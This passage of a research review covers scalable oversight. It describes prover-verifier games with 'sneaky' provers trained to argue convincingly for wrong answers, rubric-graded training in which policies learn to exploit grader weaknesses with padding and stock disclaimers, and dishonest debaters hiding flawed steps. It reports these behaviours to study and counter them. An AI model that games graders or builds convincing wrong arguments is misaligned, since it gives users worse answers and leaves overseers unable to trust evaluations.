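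These runs varied the verifier's ability and kept the prover the same, unlike the studies of summaries and hedging. However, the researchers tuned the mixture of training solutions only for the 0.1% verifier, so poor settings could explain some of the failures at other verifier sizes.

### What the contractors could judge

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments under the 45-second limit. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, those solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. The researchers assigned solutions to contractors at random and limited each person to four hours, so practice and tiredness are unlikely to explain the improvement. Training against a small model therefore made solutions easier for people to check, even though no person judged solutions during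 training.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Contractors judged them less accurately in later rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Its ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline, though practice should have made them more accurate. The human results for training without roles and for the largest verifier come from the same pilot.

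### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only on final answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, read the results as about 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Suppose a reader gains 1 point for using a right answer, loses c points for using a wrong one, and gets nothing for ignoring an answer. A reader who can't judge the 80% model's solutions and uses them all averages 0.8 − 0.2c. A reader who can perfectly judge the solutions of the more legible 60% model averages 0.6, which is better when c is above 1. If the reader instead accepts 90% of that model's right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones, the average is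 0.54 − 0.12c, which is better only when c is above 3.25.

The accuracy lost by training for legibility may also be smaller than these figures suggest. The prover reaches its answer by writing the solution that the verifier reads, so making that solution legible may restrict how the prover solves the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve problems in whatever way works best and training another to turn its working into a legible solution. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell toward the end of each round, possibly because it shared a model with the sneaky prover. The researchers also point out that they could have stopped the answer-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more legible.

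### Leaving the solver alone

Kim and Lee trained a solver, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on final answers and then left it unchanged. A translator built from the same starting model received the problem and the solver's solution, then wrote a new solution. In its faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it also received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.

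Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues' definition requires every answer to be correct, so a model that fails some problems doesn't meet it, even if its correct solutions are easy to check. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever its answer is correct.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
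| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

Translation preserves the solver's accuracy almost by design, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it. The translator did so in 99.8% of cases. The tax has disappeared only if the translations are also easier to check, which Kim and Lee didn't test on people.

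One of the paper's examples gives reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's solution gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then states the total as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution gives the same two numbers but states the total as 126. The faithful solution is much shorter than it was before training, but it omits the step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

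The low score for the older method is also hard to interpret. Besides using much smaller models, Kim and Lee gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, used a different training algorithm and stopped after four rounds instead of eight. They acknowledge that the prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have caused much of the loss.

When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator loses 2 points if its verifier score is below the average of its four attempts. If the score is above the average, the translator loses more points the further above it is, but only up to about 1.7. The reward therefore still favors an unusually convincing solution with a wrong answer over an unconvincing one, so training could make some of the solver's mistakes look more credible. Only the verifier's own training works against this.

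Even so, the design separates making a good answer checkable from choosing an answer because it is checkable. In the first section's example, the policy moved from B to the safer A because the rater couldn't tell whether B was right. A single prover can likewise use only methods the verifier can follow, and fail on problems that need other methods. A translator has to keep B and explain it well enough for the rater to confirm it. If it succeeds, the rater prefers a correct B to A and no quality is lost.

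This can't work for every answer, since some correct judgments are hard to justify in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face. A translation also needn't describe how the solver found its answer. This is a problem for someone monitoring the solver's reasoning, though not for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

### Readability in newer reasoning models

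Training on final answers has since become standard for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

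For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, language mixing grew worse without this reward but stayed under control with it. Mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. But counting words is a very shallow check, because reasoning written in a single language can still be impossible to follow.

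Jose's (2025) *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported a more serious problem. R1 and two similar models often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning before answering coherently. The evidence on R1 has since weakened. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes rerunning the R1 experiment on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of outputs scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. R1 also answered slightly more questions correctly. Jose replied that the post was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

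Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's written working contains enough information to reach an answer in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They removed the final answer from the working and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If that model reached the same answer both times, the working counted as sufficient. They then trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, using rewards based on its final answers, and sufficiency fell in 17 of them.

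This may be because the model didn't need its working. On tasks where the working ended up least informative and had little effect on the answer, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. Training on final answers puts no pressure on the working to stay informative if it doesn't help the model reach those answers.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies that didn't reduce accuracy. The first was to train the model to imitate worked examples from a stronger model before the main training. On eight tasks where sufficiency had been close to zero, 64 examples raised it to about 0.65, and 512 raised it to about 0.75. Accuracy also improved. The second was to add sufficiency to the reward. A model could exploit this by restating the question in its working, but the gains remained when the researchers deleted restatements before measuring sufficiency.

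These results suggest that the tax is avoidable on some tasks. However, the measure is lenient, because the checking model's two answers only have to match each other and the working can skip steps.

A comparison of existing models also suggests that a model can be both accurate and legible. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models increasingly long portions of the reasoning from 12 open models, and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked 11th for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helpfulness and third for accuracy.

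Longer reasoning generally helped the small models more, but it might not help a person with 45 seconds to read it. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, and the 12 models differ in too many ways to determine what caused the pattern. They also tested three reward models on problems that all 12 models had solved, and the scores had almost no relation to how helpful the reasoning was. Training on those scores would therefore do little to encourage helpful reasoning.

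### Problems without an answer key

Both prover-verifier games need known answers during training. The verifier learns from solutions labelled right or wrong, and rewarding the sneaky role requires knowing that its answer is wrong. A trained verifier can score a solution without an answer key, but Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of simple problems, so they couldn't show that it would work in other subjects. They suggest training on many subjects that have known answers, or using substitutes such as agreement between several solutions. Agreement is a weak substitute when the solutions share a mistake.

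Proofs usually have no final number to compare with an answer key, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used experts' marks instead. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal flaws. A verifier then learned to list each proof's faults and predict its mark. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its predicted mark and the mathematicians' mark.

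A verifier could get the full reward by predicting the right mark and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's score. The second model's average score for the fault reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted marks stayed as accurate as before.

The verifier's score made up 76% of the prover's reward, and the other 24% depended on how accurately the prover assessed its own proof. A worthless proof earned nothing if the prover rated it perfect, but up to 24% of the maximum reward if the prover identified its flaws.

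As the proofs became harder to mark, the researchers replaced the experts with repeated automatic checks. A proof received a low mark if enough of the verifier's reports gave that mark and review confirmed the faults they identified. It received full marks if no check found a genuine fault. This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that they agreed well with expert judgments. Experts judged that the final model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

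The method therefore works without an answer key, but it depends on experts' judgments at the start. It also treats a failure to find faults as evidence that a proof is correct. In the most intensive searches, a proof had to pass 64 checks. If each check has an independent 5% chance of catching a particular error, the error survives all 64 about 4% of the time. If the verifier can't recognize that kind of error, more checks don't help. A sneaky prover might find such errors, but Shao and colleagues didn't train one. They also didn't measure how long a person needs to check the proofs.

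## Checklists: responses graded item by item by another model

Most questions that people ask chatbots have no answer key. A question about a child's rash, for example, has many acceptable answers, which differ in what they include and how well they explain it. To train on such questions, developers often write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each one and have another language model, the grader, decide whether an answer meets each criterion. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), breaking quality into criteria makes open-ended answers practical to check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes checking against an answer key as a special case of a rubric with one criterion. CaRR also used a rubric to reward research agents for supporting their statements with citations.

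The most detailed study of what goes wrong is by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their criteria can have positive weights, for things an answer should do, or negative weights, for things it should avoid. Ignoring the minus signs, the reward is

R = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

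Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has four criteria:

- Recommends cooling the burn under running water (+5)
- Lists signs that the burn needs medical care (+3)
- Advises seeing a doctor if in doubt (+2)
- Recommends putting ice on the burn (−2)

An answer that recommends running water and seeing a doctor, and doesn't recommend ice, scores (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75. Adding a list of warning signs would raise the score to 1. A false claim that butter speeds up healing would not change the score, because no criterion covers butter.

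### A cheap grader and a better one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is substantially more expensive to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training.

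Before training, the researchers compared each grader's verdicts on the starting model's answers with the panel's majority verdict. The last two columns give wrongly credited criteria as a share of all verdicts.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

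The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, its members agreed with the experts about as well as human graders agree with each other on similar tasks. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts equally well, and GPT-4o-mini somewhat less well.

To see what training was teaching, the researchers compared versions of the policy saved 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the grader accepts it in the later version's answer but rejected it in the earlier one's. The exploitation rate is then

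weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 100 points, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39%. This estimate is cautious because a rejection counts only when all three agree.

| Grader | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
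| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise with the weak grader, so the problem wasn't limited to small models.

The rate could also rise without the policy learning new ways to fool the grader, because the grader's chance mistakes make up a larger share of new credits when real improvement slows. But the scores also diverged. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising almost to the end of training, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36.

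HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave a similar result. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. Even with the weak grader, the policy ended better than it started, at least as measured by a rubric.

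### What the graders let through

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the grader went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. There were three main kinds of error:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** A criterion asks for at least three items with an explanation of each, and the grader accepts a list without explanations.
- **Unstated content (35%).** A criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the grader accepts the recommendation alone.
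- **Loose matches (29%).** A criterion asks for a particular claim, and the grader accepts a related claim or a general discussion of the topic.

In all three kinds of error, the grader accepts something easy to recognize in place of the full requirement. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models.

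The skill of the grader seems to matter more than how many criteria it checks at once. The graders normally checked a whole rubric in one pass. When the researchers had models grade each medical criterion separately, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### Better scores, worse answers

The study's second finding concerns the medical policy trained with the strong grader, which made relatively few errors. The three panel models compared the policy's answers to 500 questions with the starting model's answers, once with the rubric and once without it. On 432 questions, a majority of the panel picked a winner both times.

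| | Without the rubric, original preferred | Without the rubric, trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| **With the rubric, original preferred** | 51 | 8 |
| **With the rubric, trained model preferred** | 304 | 69 |

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of these questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the original on 82%. (The paper's headline figures are 85.8% and 78.4%, which don't exactly match these counts.)

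When they judged without the rubric, the models also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which accounts for the collapse in concision.

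The fall in factual correctness is harder to interpret, because the rating scale counted errors. An answer with one or two minor errors was supposed to get a 5, and an answer with three or four a 3. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims would get a 5 and an answer with 30 claims a 3, even though the error rate is the same. The judges, none of which were human, also had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a judge that gave more weight to thoroughness might have preferred more of the trained model's answers.

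The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions. The panel preferred the original on 57% of them when it judged without the rubric, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. A likely reason is that the policy's answers to these questions were much shorter, at 3,444 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effect with HealthBench's more balanced criteria. But they tested the same trained policy, and judges without the rubric never saw those criteria, so the balance can't explain those judges' milder verdict.

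### Criteria that a mention can satisfy

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%.

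| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Clear style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Nothing forbidden or irrelevant | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

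The largest gain was on checklist items that require a disclaimer, which a policy can satisfy with nearly the same sentence in every medical answer. Items that require mentioning a topic had the next largest gain, ahead of items that require a specific statement about it.

It is easier to check that an answer mentions something than that the answer is correct. A grader can confirm that an answer mentions ulcers by finding the word, but to confirm that it contains no medical errors, the grader has to check every claim, including those on subjects it knows little about. The people or models who write rubrics have a similar problem, since they can list ten facts that a good answer should contain but not every false or irrelevant thing that a bad one might. Correctness then resembles the unevaluated dimensions that a policy neglects in Wang and Huang's model.

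*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an extreme example from RubricHub. The question asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers, and a parent would need only a one-sentence answer. One criterion in the rubric asks for a brief, direct answer, but others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses of each of two synonyms for the injury. A grader can check all of these quickly.

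Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They followed the same questions through training and found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was essentially uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The criteria therefore seem to encourage more claims, some of them wrong, without making each claim less reliable. They didn't train another policy on a rubric with a different balance, so they couldn't show that the balance caused the decline.

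### Changing how the criteria count

Later studies did change the reward. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used the same medical data and starting model with a different grader. Their method, FORK, combines coverage C, the weighted share of criteria met, with precision P, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. In its simplest form, the reward is

2PC / (P + C)

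To judge which sentences are necessary, the method divides one unit of credit per criterion among the sentences that address it. If five sentences repeat the same advice, each gets 0.2, and sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. An answer with 36% coverage and 25% precision scores 0.30, while one with 33% coverage and 53% precision scores 0.41.

| Reward | Coverage | Length in characters | Preferred to original |
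|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 2,432 | n/a |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage with heavier penalties | 36.4% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The two general criteria, that an answer be correct and contain nothing unnecessary, barely helped, probably because the medical rubrics in this collection already average about 30 criteria, so two more carry little weight. Asking the grader which answer was better overall worked almost as well as FORK, though with less coverage. GPT-5.4 judged the comparisons using instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues wrote. Those instructions emphasize the same qualities that FORK rewards, so the 68% may overstate how well the method works.

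*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests more directly why policies learn to favor easy criteria. In a weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet, so a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care can add no more than a reminder to drink water. When the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

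Training raised the HealthBench coverage of a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physician-written criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

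The researchers kept the wording of the training criteria but grouped them, giving credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group. The second score then ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0. It ended at 36.7 when the grader read the whole list and gave one overall score. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length wasn't the main problem. Adding up separate credits therefore caused part of the decline, though every version remained well below the untrained model's 54.1.

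The damage also depended on the subject. The comparable score fell in science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing. Two models judged the science responses without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%, so a verdict from a single judge without a rubric is weak evidence.

### What a stronger grader buys

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a stronger grader reduced the harm in both medicine and science. Overall quality, as judged by GPT-5.4 without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points in medicine, compared with 2.26 with the weaker grader, and by 0.31 points in science, compared with 1.65.

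Training may not require the most expensive grader. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of graders. At the prices they recorded, grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model. A training run with 96,000 answers would cost about $12,800 to grade with Opus and $43 with Gemma. On average, training with Gemma produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader in each test, although the researchers singled Gemma out after seeing the results. They couldn't afford to train with Opus for comparison. Very weak graders did harm, and one left the smallest Qwen3 model worse than before training.

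Plesner and colleagues scored their trained policies with rubrics, so their results can't show whether the answers became worse in ways the rubrics missed. A grader can agree well with a panel and still encourage padding. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with each of five graders, using the same rubrics. With GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader, the share of answers that reached a cap of about 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to 97% after. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and slightly raised the model's HealthBench score. Using two graders and ignoring answers on which they strongly disagreed also beat the best single grader, 0.347 to 0.339.

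Even the newest models grade inconsistently. *RAR^2* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 didn't always give the same score when they graded an answer four times. It also includes a rare test in which human experts compared 100 pairs of medical answers without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the answer from the model trained with the paper's "reliability-aware" rubrics in 72 pairs and the answer from the model trained with ordinary rubrics in nine. Better graders can also fail in ways that are harder to detect. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), policies trained with reasoning models as graders learned to write answers that fooled both those graders and the stronger judge used for evaluation.

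### Knowing when to stop

If a policy gets worse late in training, a developer can stop early, but the grader's own score gives no warning. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the policy's probabilities that doesn't require a stronger grader. They give the policy a question together with its rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in the prompt:

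Δ = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

The average is per token, so longer answers don't count for more. Δ is normally negative, because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. The closer Δ gets to zero, the more the policy answers as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score it reached without the rubric when trained with the weak grader. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it was shown them, so much of what it had to learn was to anticipate them. Because Δ measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, a developer can't use it to detect when following the rubric is making the answers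 worse.

### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric less predictable with Rubric Dropout, which removes a random part of each rubric at each training step before calculating the reward. All answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed.

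They used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested the policies on different questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
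| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the late decline but barely changed the best scores. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires a stronger judge or a signal like Δ. Hiding 60% of the criteria made the late medical score slightly worse than hiding none.

Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also hid similar criteria as a block, which raised the late scores by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

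These figures call for caution because most come from single training runs, and the one repeated case gave inconsistent results. With half of the medical criteria hidden, two runs of a four-billion-parameter model scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, while the run with nothing hidden scored 23.2. The science gains at eight billion parameters are larger and more convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged with rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropout would prevent the decline in concision and relevance that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

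### Planting a weakness in the grader

Real graders have many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. For *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) planted known weaknesses in a grader. They added 0.5 to its normal score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tried each feature on medical conversations and on general instructions, making eight settings.

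In six of them, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its normal score levelled off or fell while the total kept rising. The problem therefore isn't limited to medical and science rubrics. But the bonuses were artificial, and the experiment tested only errors by the grader, not rubrics that leave out important qualities.

Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the feature, and began sooner for features that already tended to appear in good answers. It then spread quickly for every feature except the format, which the model managed only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly. A larger bonus didn't make the format spread faster. How hard a feature is for the policy to produce can therefore matter as much as how hard it is for the grader to check.

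Wang and colleagues also tested ways of detecting the problem from training records, without telling the detectors which feature earned the bonus. Monitors that examined each training step separately missed three of the six cases. An AI agent that compared answers from early and late in training found all six and estimated when exploitation began with an average error of 20 steps.

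## Giving raters help, time and occasional deep checks

Prover-verifier games train a policy to write answers that are easier to check. Developers can also improve the checking itself by training the raters, as Stiennon and colleagues did, or by using a stronger automatic grader. They can have a model point out flaws, have two models debate for the rater, or spend more of the budget on thorough checks. Any of these could let training reward quality that raters used to miss, but the policy will adapt to any weaknesses in the new check.

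### Critiques written by models

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to find flaws in summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Raters then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, with no time limit. Some raters were given eight suggestions from the model, and they reported about 50% more flaws than those without suggestions, in roughly the same time.

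Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also used misleading summaries, each written with a deliberate flaw. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't. With help, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.4.

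Critiques can only reveal flaws that the critic can put into words. Saunders and colleagues' measurements suggest that models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and this gap wasn't clearly smaller in larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to review code using human preferences between critiques. A critique of unfamiliar code can be as hard to check as the code itself. Contractors therefore inserted a subtle bug into a program and described it before ranking several critiques of that program, so they had a known bug to check the critiques against. Without the inserted bugs, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

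CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own errors. But it reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it found alone. They reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT did, though still more than people working without it.

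The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Even so, raters had evidently approved many faulty answers.

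Both projects measured only the raters. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test, training policies with and without the critic's help, was too expensive. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent biases, which a reward model would learn.

### Newer critics

More recent AI critics still raise false problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers, so a second AI critic probably reveals less than a second person would.

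*RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic model when its critique leads another model to a better answer, so no rater has to judge whether the critique sounds right. The critiques raised two models' accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition by 6.8% and 7.2%. This shows that the critiques help models revise their answers, but not that they help raters.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether critics help weaker models judge answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected right answers. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

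In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and it made the judge less careful. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in 16–31% when it had one, because it tended to summarize the critique instead of testing it. A critique can therefore become another easy-to-check feature. Elasky and colleagues didn't train a policy on the improved verdicts either.

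### Attacking one step of an argument

In a debate, two models argue about an answer and a rater decides which of them is right. Suppose one model supports its answer with an argument of 1,024 steps, and the other has found an error in one step. The first model gives the conclusion the argument has reached by its midpoint, and the second picks the half that contains the error. They then divide that half in the same way, and after ten rounds the rater has only one step to check. If each step takes five minutes to check, the rater spends five minutes instead of the roughly 85 hours needed to check them all.

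*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large code change, and another objects that a function returns the wrong value. Their dispute narrows until it depends on which version of a library the live system uses. A person can look this up without understanding the rest of the change.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) quantifies this saving. For any problem that an efficient debate can settle, the judge needs to inspect only about log n bits of the transcript, where n is the size of the problem. Such results usually assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the faulty step.

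Real debaters may not be able to find the flaw in a false argument. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know contains an error, though neither knows where. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no actual factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it will probably attack a true one and lose.

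### Betting on the parts of an argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution changes the opponent's task. The first model, the prover, still divides its argument into subclaims. The second, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks the estimator's probability as too high or too low. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if the direction is right and loses that amount if it is wrong.

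Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Hiding the error therefore no longer helps the prover, and the estimator can still label the argument as a whole false.

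This protection has a price, because some correct arguments are fragile too. The theory measures fragility with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. A claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, has a ρ of 4. A claim that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 100, since one unknown error among them is enough to overturn it. In a debate that goes d levels deep, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only

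1/ρ^(d+1)

With three levels, that is 1 in 256 when ρ is 4 and 1 in 100 million when ρ is 100. Even 1 in 256 might be hard to detect in the noise of real training.

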